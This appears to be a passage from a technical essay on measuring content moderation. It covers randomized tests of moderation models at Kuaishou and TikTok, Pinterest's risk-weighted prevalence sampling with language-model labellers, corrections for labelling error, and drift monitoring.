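Randomly assigning posts to moderation systems works well for counting the views that enforcement prevents, but not for measuring deterrence. If removals persuade users to break the rules 10% less often, violations fall by 10% among the posts assigned to each system, and the comparison shows no difference. Copies of the same content make removal look more effective than it is. When a service removes one copy of a scam and leaves up another, some people who would have seen the first copy see the second instead, which inflates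 the view count of the copy left up.

The systems themselves can also carry effects from one group to the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment in which control users began to watch more recent content, although their recommendation algorithm had not changed, because both groups' algorithms were learning from the same data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a similar effect through shared pools of content and predicts that it would shrink the measured difference. In moderation, this could happen if the candidate added the images it removed to a shared database of known violating images. The incumbent would then block the same images for the control group, and the experiment would underestimate the candidate's effect.

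### KuaiMod and the videos that users report

*VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested KuaiMod, a moderation model with 7 billion parameters, on Kuaishou. KuaiMod reads a video's images, title, on-screen text, speech transcript and comments. It first describes the images and looks for explicit violations. If the case is still unclear, it considers viewers' reactions in the comments. It then picks a category and gives reasons. The number of violation categories grew from 15 to more than 100.

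KuaiMod learned from worked explanations that a larger model wrote and people checked and corrected. In a second stage, it trained on pairs of its own right and wrong answers to the same case. On a benchmark of 1,000 videos, it reached 92.4% accuracy, with 97% precision and 85% recall on violations. The benchmark is easier than live traffic. Lu and colleagues took its non-violating videos from a queue of high-quality content that reviewers had checked and no user had reported, and its violations from heavily reported or disliked videos. They kept only cases on which annotators agreed.

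KuaiMod can update every day from new cases. It looks for disagreements between the model and users, such as a video that KuaiMod approved but many viewers reported. Human reviewers decide which was right. If KuaiMod was wrong, its old answer and a corrected one become a new training pair. If KuaiMod was right, the larger model writes an explanation of why viewers might dislike the video even though it breaks no rule. A few hundred cases are enough for an update. Cases where the model and users make the same mistake never reach a reviewer this way.

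In the live test, KuaiMod judged only videos that users had reported more than five times. Kuaishou stopped promoting the ones it found violating. The table gives the changes on two parts of the service, each with over 10 million daily users:

| | User report rate | Daily users | Total time spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nebula | −24.34% | +0.016% | −0.002% |
| Featured | −18.98% | −0.002% | +0.012% |

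Reports fell sharply, so users were evidently seeing less of what they objected to. Lu and colleagues don't give the test's length, group sizes or margins of error. The changes in daily users and time spent are small enough that they could easily be noise, but there is no sign that moderation drove people away.

The report rate is less informative about the quality of KuaiMod's verdicts. A video with six reports will probably attract more, so hiding it reduces reports whether or not it breaks a rule. If such videos received 30% of all reports, hiding four-fifths of them at random would cut reports by 24%, about as much as KuaiMod did on Nebula. Hiding an innocent video that rivals had reported as a prank would also count as a success. Having people label a sample of the hidden videos would have measured precision. The restriction also means that the test doesn't measure how well KuaiMod handles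 violations that few people report, such as a scam that its victims haven't yet noticed.

KuaiMod's daily updates make it harder to predict results after a full launch. During a test, control viewers still see the videos that KuaiMod has hidden from others, and their likes and comments can reveal a mistake. After launch, a wrongly hidden video gets few new reactions, so the updates would correct missed violations more readily than wrongly hidden videos.

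### MatchLite and copied videos

TikTok's experiment with MatchLite is better documented and has a clear existing system to compare against. *MatchLM2Lite* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to reduce views of videos that copy others and add little or nothing original. When somebody publishes a video, a search finds the existing video that looks most like it. MatchLite then scores the pair by comparing their images, sound and text. TikTok recommends high-scoring videos less often but doesn't remove them. MatchLite learned partly by imitating a larger model, which needs 35 times as much computation per comparison.

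TikTok tested MatchLite for two weeks on 10% of its traffic, split between two randomly assigned groups of users. The existing system, which compared only images, scored videos for the control group, and MatchLite scored them for the treatment group. Views of copied videos were 2.5% lower with MatchLite, and time spent on the platform did not change significantly. TikTok then moved all its traffic to MatchLite.

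The offline results would have suggested a much larger improvement. With thresholds set for 80% precision, recall rose from 43.4% for the image-only model to 66.9% for MatchLite, so the share of copies missed fell by 42%, from 56.6% to 33.1%. If detecting a copy had stopped all views of it, and all copies had been equally popular, views would also have fallen by about 42%.

The gap has several plausible explanations. A demoted video still gets some views. The offline test contained only pairs that a visual search had found, so it left out copies that the search would miss. The two groups also shared one pool of videos. If MatchLite's demotions made a copy less popular overall, the recommendation system might have shown it less to control users too, which would hide part of the benefit. Fan and colleagues don't explain how they decided which of the viewed videos were copies. If they relied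 on the old image-only model, they would have missed copies that can be recognised only by their sound or text.

The test also provides little evidence of how copyists would respond. If the two groups were equal in size, MatchLite controlled what about 5% of viewers saw, so a copyist kept at least 95% of the usual audience. After the full launch, copyists have much more reason to stop or to disguise their copies better.

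### Measuring exposure in every experiment

Time spent and reports are easy to count, but measuring exposure to violating content requires labels. At Pinterest, labelling about 60,000 samples per group per day would take on the order of a billion labels a year for each category of content. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper system that Pinterest has used since January 2026.

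An existing model gives every item a score for the category. Pinterest divides the scores into ranges, or buckets, and uses items that a large language model has labelled to estimate what share of views in each bucket truly belong to the category. These labels come from the company's daily sampling system, so they cost nothing extra. For each arm of an experiment, meaning each group of users, the system then calculates

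prevalence in the arm = sum over buckets of (share of the arm's views in the bucket × share of the bucket's views that belong to the category).

The first factor comes from the arm's own viewing logs. The second is the same for every experiment until Pinterest next updates the calibration. Here is an invented example with three buckets:

| Score | Share in the category | Control views | Treatment views |
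|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 0.5% | 95% | 97% |
| Middle | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| High | 80% | 2% | 0% |

The control arm's prevalence is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 20% + 0.02 × 80%, or about 2.7%. The treatment replaces all high-scoring items with low-scoring ones, which lowers prevalence to about 1.1%.

This works only if enough items with rare high scores are labelled. In Pinterest's data, about 80% of views fell in the lowest of ten score buckets and only about 2% in each of the others. A sample of 10,000 drawn by views alone would have contained fewer than 200 items from each higher bucket. Pinterest therefore samples in proportion to views multiplied by score, which gives every bucket at least 7% of the sample, and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

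The system measures about 100 experiments and 250 arms a day, in six categories. That is more than 20 times as many arms as direct labelling covered on the same budget.

#### How well the cheap measure agrees with direct labelling

Pinterest has compared the system with direct labelling by a language model in about 300 audits. In 92% of them, the system's 95% confidence interval contained the estimate from direct labelling. This is a good result because the direct-labelling estimate also has sampling error. If the two estimates were independent, unbiased and equally precise, the expected figure would be about 83%.

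The two intervals overlapped in 96% of audits, but under the same assumptions they should overlap more than 99% of the time. About 12 of the 300 audits showed a clear disagreement, when we would expect about two. Many of the close matches may also come from daily checks of the whole platform. Agreement is easier to achieve there than in one arm of an experiment, because the reference uses the same stream of labels that Pinterest uses to calibrate the cheap measure.

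The audits also compare levels, while an experiment needs the difference between two arms. In one test, Pinterest filtered out items that scored at least 0.70 for one category or at least 0.10 for another:

| | Control | Filtered | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First category, direct labels | 3.61% | 2.91% | 0.70 |
| First category, cheap measure | 3.81% | 2.78% | 1.03 |
| Second category, direct labels | 1.32% | 1.01% | 0.31 |
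| Second category, cheap measure | 1.36% | 0.87% | 0.49 |

Xu and colleagues say that the effects agree in sign and magnitude, and that every cheap estimate lies within the reference's 95% interval. However, the 0.87% estimate is below its interval, which starts at 0.91%. The cheap measure also overestimated the fall by about 50% in both categories, because it modestly overestimated the control arm and underestimated the filtered arm. Its figure for the fall is just outside the reference's margin of error in each category, which is about 0.28 points for the first and 0.15 for the second.

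A team that filters by a score and then measures success by the same score risks overstating the filter's effect. The formula counts the filter as removing the average share of true cases in each high-score bucket, even if the score is less accurate on the part of the service being tested. The items that replace the filtered ones may cause a second error, because someone who often sees the filtered category may get similar items that the model wrongly scores low.

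In the invented example, suppose only 60% of the high-scoring views belonged to the category, and 10% of the views that replaced them do. The true fall is 2% × (60% − 10%), or one percentage point, but the formula gives 2% × (80% − 0.5%), or about 1.6 points. Over time, authors who learn to evade the model would widen the gap. Nextdoor's 95% reduction has the same weakness, since Perspective scores determined both which posts to hide and which views to count as offensive.

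Directly labelling content from each arm would fix the problem for experiments that filter on the score. The score-based measure is safer when the change being tested is unrelated to the score. In a test of a new menu icon, for example, neither the score-based measure nor direct labelling showed a significant change in either category.

To detect small effects, Pinterest compares the experiment's arms every day and counts how often the difference has the same sign. One experiment reduced a category's prevalence by about 4%. A single round of direct labelling could not distinguish this from chance (p ≈ 0.31), but the daily differences were consistently negative (p < 0.001). The test treats the days as independent, but the same users stay in each arm throughout. If one arm happened to start with more people who like the category, the difference could have the same sign every day without any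 treatment effect. Ten such days in a row would give a p-value of 0.002. Comparing the arms before the experiment began would help rule this out.

### Can an A/B test pick the worse system?

Random assignment removes systematic differences between groups, but chance differences remain. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) argue in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that an ordinary A/B test can therefore lead to the worse of two algorithms being chosen more often than an offline evaluation does.

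Simulated tests of video recommendation used Kuaishou records that cover almost every combination of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, which showed which algorithm was truly better. In 10,000 trials with two fairly similar algorithms, comparing the average outcomes of two random groups picked the worse algorithm 27.49% of the time. An offline method that used data from just one of the algorithms was wrong 9.05% of the time. It weighted each outcome by how much more or less often the other algorithm would have made the same choice. For example, if the other algorithm would show a video twice as often, the outcome counted double.

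The offline estimate of each algorithm's performance was noisier, but the comparison between them was more accurate. The reason is the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

In an A/B test, the two groups are independent, so the covariance between their estimates is zero. If one group happens to contain unusually enthusiastic users, its algorithm looks better. In an offline test, the same users raise both estimates, so much of the error cancels out in the difference. The same is true when two moderation models are compared on the same posts.

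The offline method has three conditions. The old algorithm must choose at random with known probabilities, it must have some chance of making every choice the new one would make, and the two must be fairly similar, or a few outcomes get enormous weights. Most moderation systems fail the second condition. If the old algorithm always removes posts above a threshold, its records can't show what would have happened had the new one left them up, which is the selective-labels problem again. The main experiments were also small, with 50 to 500 observations, and a test with millions of users would make far fewer errors of this kind. But if violations are rare, even a large platform may have few informative cases.

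Konishi and colleagues propose a better way to analyse A/B tests. Their method multiplies each outcome by (a − b) ÷ (a + b), where a and b are the probabilities that algorithms A and B would make the choice the user received. It then averages the results within each group and adds the two averages. In the simulations, it needed 100 to 200 observations to bring the error rate down to 5%, compared with 350 to 400 for the ordinary method.

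This could work well for moderation, even with fixed thresholds. If both systems would treat a post alike, a equals b and the post gets a weight of zero. Otherwise, its weight is 1 in A's group and −1 in B's. The method therefore compares outcomes only for posts on which the systems disagree. In the earlier example, they disagreed on 1,200 of a million posts, and the other 998,800 contributed only noise. The team would have to run both models on every post in both groups, as in a shadow run. Each outcome must also belong to a particular post, such as the number of reports it receives. The method can't isolate the effect of one verdict on whether somebody visits next month, and it doesn't correct for interference.

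### Withholding protection from a control group

A test like TikTok's is fairly easy to justify, at least while it is uncertain whether the candidate system is better and the team is ready to stop if one group does much worse. The control group keeps the protection it already had, and the people who get the candidate system also take a risk, because it may remove innocent posts.

Meta's holdouts are harder to defend because the company leaves up content that it has already designated as violating. The version of the page updated in March 2026 allows a delay of up to 28 days, while an undated copy from Meta gives a limit of 7 days, so the company has apparently changed the rule. Meta never delays action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation. It argues that the holdouts show which enforcement reduces harm, and so where to invest. That is a real benefit, since a platform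 that never tests its enforcement could spend years on measures that don't work. But many posts get most of their views within days, so enforcement after 28 days does little to limit how many people see them.

An experiment can also harm people who are not taking part in it. Someone named in an abusive post can be harmed when their neighbours read it, whichever experimental group the named person is in. Viewers' consent, even if a platform asked for it, would not cover the person named. A reasonable design would exclude posts that threaten or expose an identifiable person, use the smallest sample that can answer the question, and end each delay in moderation as soon as the team has the data.

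Outside ethics review can come too late to protect members while a trial is running, as it did for both Nextdoor studies. Yale's ethics board approved the first in May 2023, more than nine months after the trial began, and the second in October 2024, more than ten months after it began. Nextdoor built the filters and gave the academics data without names, so the board may have been reviewing only the analysis.

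Bans need a different kind of experiment, because banning people at random would be indefensible. A platform could instead take the accounts that the candidate flags for a ban and randomly vary how many human reviewers must confirm each one, with a minimum of one. Comparing how many bans survive appeal would show whether a second reviewer prevents mistakes.

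## Measuring harm and drift with daily random samples

When an experiment ends and the platform moves all traffic to the new model, no control group remains. The team still has to measure how much violating content people see each day and whether that amount is changing.

Counting the model's flags doesn't measure how much harmful content is on the platform, because the count leaves out every violation the model missed. If spammers find a spelling that halves the amount of spam the model catches, the number of flags drops just as it would if there were less spam.

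User reports catch some of the violations that moderation misses, but only if somebody sees the content, recognises the violation and wants it removed. People who went looking for forbidden content have little reason to report it. Other indirect signals can fail too. In a case outside moderation, *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in LinkedIn's search that raised the rate of poor matches, judged against a written policy, by 40% in a week, while the closest engagement measure barely changed.

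A probability sample avoids these gaps. The team selects content at random, giving everything people viewed a known, non-zero chance of selection, and labels the sample, which includes content that no model flagged and no user reported. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. Across Pinterest's policies, the measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

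Prevalence is a share of views, so a violating post counts in proportion to how often it is seen. Because it is an average, it doesn't show how many people saw violating content. *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that a Meta data scientist told a New Mexico jury that banned content makes up 0.35% of what teenagers see on Instagram. If each teenager sees 200 posts a day and the banned ones are spread randomly, about half of all teenagers see at least one every day. If a tenth of teenagers see all the banned posts, each of them sees about seven a day. Pinterest's term for the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item is "user reach". Measuring it requires sampling users as well as content, which Dobi and colleagues leave for later work.

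### Using risk scores to choose the sample

The simplest design picks views at random. If 0.1% of views are of violating content, a sample of 10,000 views contains about ten violations. Ten violations are compatible with a true prevalence from 0.05% to 0.18%, so a sample of this size would often miss a 50% rise in prevalence.

Pinterest gets more violations out of the same number of labels by using the risk scores that its enforcement models have already produced. Each item receives a sampling weight:

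weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the chance of selection. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production, so the weight is roughly views multiplied by score. The small constant ε keeps items with very low scores eligible for selection. An item without a score gets a substitute score, such as the day's median, so new content can also enter the sample.

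The system has to select from a stream of tens of millions of items. For each item, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) ÷ weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Larger weights tend to give smaller results, so items with larger weights are more likely to be kept. The system needs to hold only the current selection in memory.

This sample contains far too many risky items to represent what people saw. The Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, based on a 1943 method by the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, corrects for that by dividing each item's views by its chance of being drawn:

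estimated prevalence = sum of (views ÷ draw probability) over violating items ÷ sum of (views ÷ draw probability) over all sampled items.

An item's draw probability is its weight divided by the total weight of everything viewed that day. That total is the same for every item, so it cancels, and weights can stand in for probabilities. Here is an invented sample of three items, ignoring ε:

| Item | Views | Score | Weight | Views ÷ weight | Violates policy |
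|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Cake recipe | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | No |
| Swimwear photo | 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | No |
| Explicit photo | 500 | 0.80 | 400 | 1.25 | Yes |

With Pinterest's settings, each sampled item counts for 1 ÷ score, so the estimate is 1.25 ÷ (100 + 10 + 1.25), or about 1.1%, although a third of the sampled items violate policy. An item's views aren't included in its count because they already raised its chance of selection.

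One daily sample can also give separate estimates for each country or part of the app. Pinterest stores how many of each sampled item's views came from each segment and uses those counts in place of the item's total views. If 50 of the explicit photo's 500 views came from Brazil, it would count for 0.125 in the Brazilian estimate. Estimates for small segments are less precise because they are based on fewer violations.

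#### Why the scores don't become labels

A team can use a model's scores to choose a sample without the estimate inheriting the model's blind spots, because the scores cancel out on average. An item with draw probability p contributes its views divided by p each time it is drawn, so its average contribution is its actual number of views, whatever its score. Whether it counts as a violation depends only on the label it receives afterwards.

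Suppose the cake recipe contains an explicit image that the enforcement model missed. Its low score makes it unlikely to be drawn, but when it is drawn, it counts 80 times as much as the explicit photo that the model detected. Over many samples, missed violations therefore count in proportion to how common they are. The measure that Xu and colleagues use for experiments doesn't correct for missed violations in this way, because it estimates an item's chance of violating policy from its score.

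The cost of a poor score is lower precision. Dobi and colleagues tested this on an artificial population of 300,000 items with a true prevalence of 0.48%. They drew 10,000 items at a time, repeated this 500 times, and then made the scores worse at separating violating items from innocent ones:

| Quality of scores | Bias in the estimate | Width of 95% interval | Violating share of sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
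| Original | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% |
| Moderately degraded | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% |
| Severely degraded | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% |

The intervals widened by 27% and 63%, while the bias stayed within simulation noise. Whenever Pinterest updates the enforcement model behind the scores, it makes a similar check on live data by running the measurement with both the old and new scores. So far, the differences have been modest changes in interval width.

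### How precise the estimate is

In production, sampling by both scores and views, rather than views alone, multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 for three policies. In the simulation, the share rose about fourfold and the interval narrowed by 46%. Sampling by views alone would have needed more than three times as many labels to reach the same precision.

The interval depends on how unevenly the sampled items count. Let a be an item's count, such as the 100, 10 and 1.25 in the example, and let y be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For a large sample,

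standard error ≈ √(sum of a² × (y − estimate)²) ÷ sum of a,

and the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Because a few items can dominate the sum, Pinterest also resamples the day's items many times, recalculates the estimate each time, and flags days when a handful of heavily counted violations drive the result.

Effective sample size, a simpler warning sign, is the number of equally counted items that would be as informative as the sample. It equals the square of the summed counts divided by the sum of the squared counts. For the three items above it is 1.2, because the recipe outweighs the other two.

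Effective sample size is easy to misread in this design. In the simulation, sampling by views alone counted every item equally, so 10,000 labels had an effective size of 10,000. Adding the scores reduced it to about 4,300, yet the interval narrowed by almost half. The formula treats any unequal counting as a loss of precision, but most of the error in measuring a rare event comes from having few violations. When the scores deteriorated severely, effective sample size rose slightly while precision fell. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the number of violations found.

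A very low effective sample size is still a good reason to worry. When Dobi and colleagues raised the exponent γ to 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the effective sample size dropped to about 100 out of 10,000. The interval was 2.9 times as wide as with an exponent of 1, and the average estimate was 7.5% too high. The scores cancel out over many draws, but a sample that depends on a few very large counts behaves like a very small one. The paper recommends the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

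### When the labeller makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the labels are correct. Pinterest used to label each item by majority vote among three people, but it now uses a large language model that reads the item and the policy and returns a label with a short reason. Dobi and colleagues report a saving of more than tenfold, while Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, report over thirtyfold. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, never to take action against a post or a user.

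The formula for a model's flag rate applies to the labeller too. With r for the labeller's recall and f for its false positive rate,

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence).

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, correct labels contribute 0.09 percentage points and wrong ones about 0.1. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the truth, from a labeller that is right about 99.9% of the time. The same labeller does much better on more common violations:

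| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Relative error | Wrong share of measured violations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | +990% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | +90% | 53% |
| 1% | 1.0% | about 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 4.6% | −8% | 2% |

Missed violations can lower the measured share of violating views by at most 10% here, however rare violations are. The error from false positives has no such limit, because non-violating views vastly outnumber violating ones. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level. Most of the false positives its experts examine are borderline material, so even an inflated measurement partly reflects content that users would find unpleasant.

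A steady error also makes real changes look smaller. If true prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured figure rises only 47%, from 0.19% to 0.28%. A team that looks only at the trend, assuming that a constant bias cancels out, would underestimate how fast the problem is growing.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the team knows r and f, it can solve for the true prevalence, just as it can from a model's flag rate:

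true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f).

In the example, (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives back 0.1%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

The formula doesn't work when r equals f, because the labeller then marks violating and innocent items equally often and its verdicts carry no information. It also gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible, when f is larger than the measured prevalence. For example, if the labeller marks 0.08% of views as violating and the team believes f is 0.1%, the corrected prevalence is −0.02%. In that case, either the count was unusually low by chance or the assumed f is wrong.

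Uncertainty about f is a more common problem. With independent estimates of r and f, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

[Var(measured) + prevalence² × Var(r) + (1 − prevalence)² × Var(f)] ÷ (r − f)².

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the multiplier on Var(r) is one in a million, while the multiplier on Var(f) is almost 1, so nearly all of any error in f carries over into the corrected prevalence. Experts would have to check about 15,000 innocent items to estimate an f of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points. Even then, the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.16%, before counting the error from the daily sample.

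An analysis that treats a test's error rates as exactly known reports a narrow interval that can hide a lot of uncertainty, as two medical surveys show. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, correct an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, make the same point about a Spanish survey of Covid antibodies, in which about 5% of people tested positive. The true figure was about 6.1% if the test never gave a false positive, but about 1.9% if its false positive rate was 3.5%, the highest its validation data allowed.

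#### Error rates that don't carry over

The correction also needs values of r and f that are accurate for the content being measured. Suppose true prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.08% in a month, but new slang raises the labeller's false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.13%. If the team still uses the old rate, its corrected figure rises to 0.113%, showing a 13% increase in prevalence when there was actually a 20% decrease.

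Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. A language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and its error rates differed greatly between the two. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both, the corrected results ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. A moderation team runs a similar risk when it uses one set of error rates to compare months, countries or kinds of content.

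The error rates should also come from a sample drawn the same way as the daily one. Labellers may do worse on widely viewed or risky items, and those errors affect prevalence more than errors on obscure ones. Pinterest has people check a random part of each day's sample, which makes it possible to estimate r and f with the right weights.

The company's gold set, which policy experts labelled, can't supply these rates because it has a balanced mix of violating and innocent items and includes many difficult cases. On the gold set for adult content, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged innocent items 48 percentage points more often than a single human reviewer did. If it did the same on live traffic, it would mark about half of everything on Pinterest as adult content. The gold set is useful for comparing labellers on hard cases, but the f in the correction has to reflect live traffic, where most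 cases are easy.

No correction to the measured rate can help if the labeller flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the work of an AI agent for ordering food. In one batch, the checker raised no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or less when the measured rate is zero, so it would not have revealed these defects.

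Pinterest usually publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. This is sensible, because correcting a negligible error would add noise for little benefit. But for very rare violations, the team has to check many thousands of non-violating items to find out whether f has reached that threshold.

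### The smallest change the system can detect

Daily estimates vary by chance, so Pinterest averages them over seven days before looking for changes. The smallest reliably detectable change between two weeks can be calculated in a few steps.

Let σ be the standard error of one day's estimate. If errors on different days are independent, a seven-day average has a standard error of σ ÷ √7, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/7). A test at the usual 5% level requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. The half-width of the daily 95% interval is 1.96σ, so

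smallest detectable change ÷ daily half-width = (2.80 ÷ 1.96) × √(2/7) ≈ 0.76.

If the daily interval extends 8% either side of the estimate, the system can detect a relative weekly change of about 6%, such as from 0.100% to 0.106%.

A half-width of 8% requires at least 600 violating items in each day's sample. At a prevalence of 0.1%, sampling by views alone would take 600,000 labels a day, and a 6- to 11-fold gain from risk scores would reduce that to about 55,000 to 100,000. Pinterest's typical budgets are of that order, with 50,000 labels a day to detect a 6.0% change in one policy, 100,000 for 6.5% in another, and 10,000 for 5.0% in a third.

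These figures are a best case, because real fluctuations last for several days when a popular topic or a change in the labeller affects more than one sample. If the correlation between daily deviations is 0.5 one day apart, 0.25 two days apart and so on, the smallest detectable change rises from 6% to about 9%. Dobi and colleagues recommend checking the formula against past data for this reason. They also report that for many policies, day-to-day movement comes less from sampling error than from ambiguous cases and shifts in what people are viewing, neither of which would be reduced by buying more labels.

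Labelling errors further increase the smallest change in prevalence that the sample can detect. In the earlier example, about half the measured violations are false positives, so a 6% change in the measured figure corresponds to a change of about 13% in true prevalence.

Pinterest alerts an on-call member of staff when the weekly shift exceeds the smallest detectable change for that policy. This rule is stricter than the statistical test behind the formula. If the threshold is 6%, a true change of exactly 6% triggers an alert only half the time, and the true change has to be about 8% for an 80% chance of an alert. With one comparison a week and independent errors, the rule would produce a false alarm about once every four years, while alerting on every statistically significant difference would produce two or three a year. A team that measures dozens of policies in many countries needs something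 like the stricter rule to avoid spending much of its time on noise.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm can mean that users are seeing more harmful content or that the labeller has changed. False positives inflate the estimate for rare violations, so Pinterest treats an unexpected rise as suspect until staff have investigated it. Staff rerun the labeller on the same sampled items and send the violations that most affect the estimate to policy experts. If the labeller is at fault, they re-estimate r and f, apply the correction and recalculate the estimates for the affected days.

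Rerunning the labeller on the same items removes sampling error from the comparison, but it can't expose a mistake that the labeller makes consistently. If a software update made the labeller stricter, it will be just as strict on the second run. Relabelling items from before and after the rise with the same version is more informative. If the older items now also produce the higher figure, the labeller has changed. If they still produce the old figure, the content has probably changed, although new content that confuses an unchanged labeller would give the same result. The experts' review checks for this.

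Some verdicts will differ between runs even when the content is the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four language models judge pairs of answers ten times each, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still flipped between runs, depending on the model. The flips were concentrated in close calls and largely averaged out in overall rankings. They matter more when a prevalence estimate depends on a few heavily weighted items, so a team should run the labeller on those items several times before drawing a conclusion.

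Experts separately review widely viewed violations that turn up in the sample day after day. Some expose an ambiguity in the policy, which experts then clarify. Some belong to a new kind of abuse, which the enforcement team needs to know about. The rest are labelling errors, and Pinterest adds them to the gold set and uses them to improve the prompt.

Unexpected falls in measured harm deserve the same scrutiny as rises. If a labeller's recall drops from 90% to 72%, measured harm will fall by up to a fifth with no change in what users see. A team that investigates only rises would wrongly credit that fall to its enforcement.

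### Keeping the labeller constant

A change of model could easily cause a drop that large. Pinterest compared several language models with a single human reviewer on one policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 percentage points above the reviewer's and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points below, an 18-point gap between models that many teams would have considered interchangeable. Pinterest therefore fixes the model version where it can, stores the model, prompt and policy versions with every label, and requires every new model to pass a test on the gold set.

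Keeping the model version fixed is hard when another company hosts the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that Google's auto-updated model names always point to the latest stable version, and that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" has referred to several models in succession. Even a specific version can behave differently over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a hosted model's answers in June and August under the same identifier. One component of its bias had halved while another had not changed, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. A moderation team should likewise track recall and false positives separately, since a rise in one can offset a fall in the other.

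Providers also retire models, as *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out, so every fixed version eventually has to be replaced. Running the old and new labellers on the same daily samples for a few weeks before the switch would directly measure how much the change of labeller shifts the results.

Between such switches, Pinterest uses the gold set for two regular checks. The first tests whether the system is stable. Tian and colleagues rerun the same model and prompt on the version of the gold set that they used to establish the labeller's original performance. Because nothing in the test has changed, a significant difference in the results points to a technical fault, such as a bug in the pipeline or a change in the software that serves the model. The gold set's difficult items help reveal small shifts, because a labeller that has become slightly stricter will change its labels on borderline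 cases first.

To test whether content has drifted, Pinterest evaluates the labeller on the newest items in the gold set. If performance drops significantly, the team investigates and may change the prompt. A drop is hard to interpret, however, because Pinterest deliberately fills each new batch with items unlike those already in the set, so the labeller may always do worse on the latest batch. It would be fairer to compare its performance with how well it did on earlier batches when they were new.

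### When the policy changes

A new policy can change the measured prevalence overnight even if users see the same content. Le and colleagues warn that such jumps look like system failures unless every policy has a version number. A change in how labellers apply an existing policy can have the same effect. Meta, for example, attributed a rise in the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram to better training for its labellers.

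Pinterest's experts first relabel the gold set under the new policy. Comparing the old and new labels shows which kinds of content the change affects before any labeller or enforcement model starts using the new rule. Tian and colleagues then test all the labellers, human and machine, only against the new labels.

When a policy changes, Pinterest also backfills the series by relabelling older stored samples under the new policy, which keeps the trend comparable. Suppose measured prevalence jumps from 0.10% to 0.16% on the day a rule takes effect. If the previous month's samples have a prevalence of 0.15% under the new rule, the wider definition accounts for most of the jump, and the remaining 0.01 percentage points may be a real increase or noise. Backfilling needs no new sampling because the stored views and draw probabilities are still valid.

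The backfilled figures will be less precise than the originals. The old risk scores targeted the old policy, so newly banned content probably had low scores and rarely entered the sample. Each such item in the sample gets a large weight, which widens the interval. Pinterest also deletes samples after a set time, so it can apply a new definition only to the samples it still has.

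## What published error rates and appeals reveal

Platforms keep most of their daily measurements private, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish or are legally required to publish. In December 2025, Meta published its first estimates of how often it removes content wrongly. It estimated that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of that year.

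### The same mistakes with two denominators

Meta said that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, and that it wrongly removed fewer than one in a thousand of the items people posted. The second figure is far smaller because it is a share of everything posted, and Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted that quarter.

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. At 90% precision, the Facebook count implies about 365 million removals in total. If people posted 200 billion items across both services, about one in 3,800 was wrongly removed, well below Meta's limit of one in a thousand.

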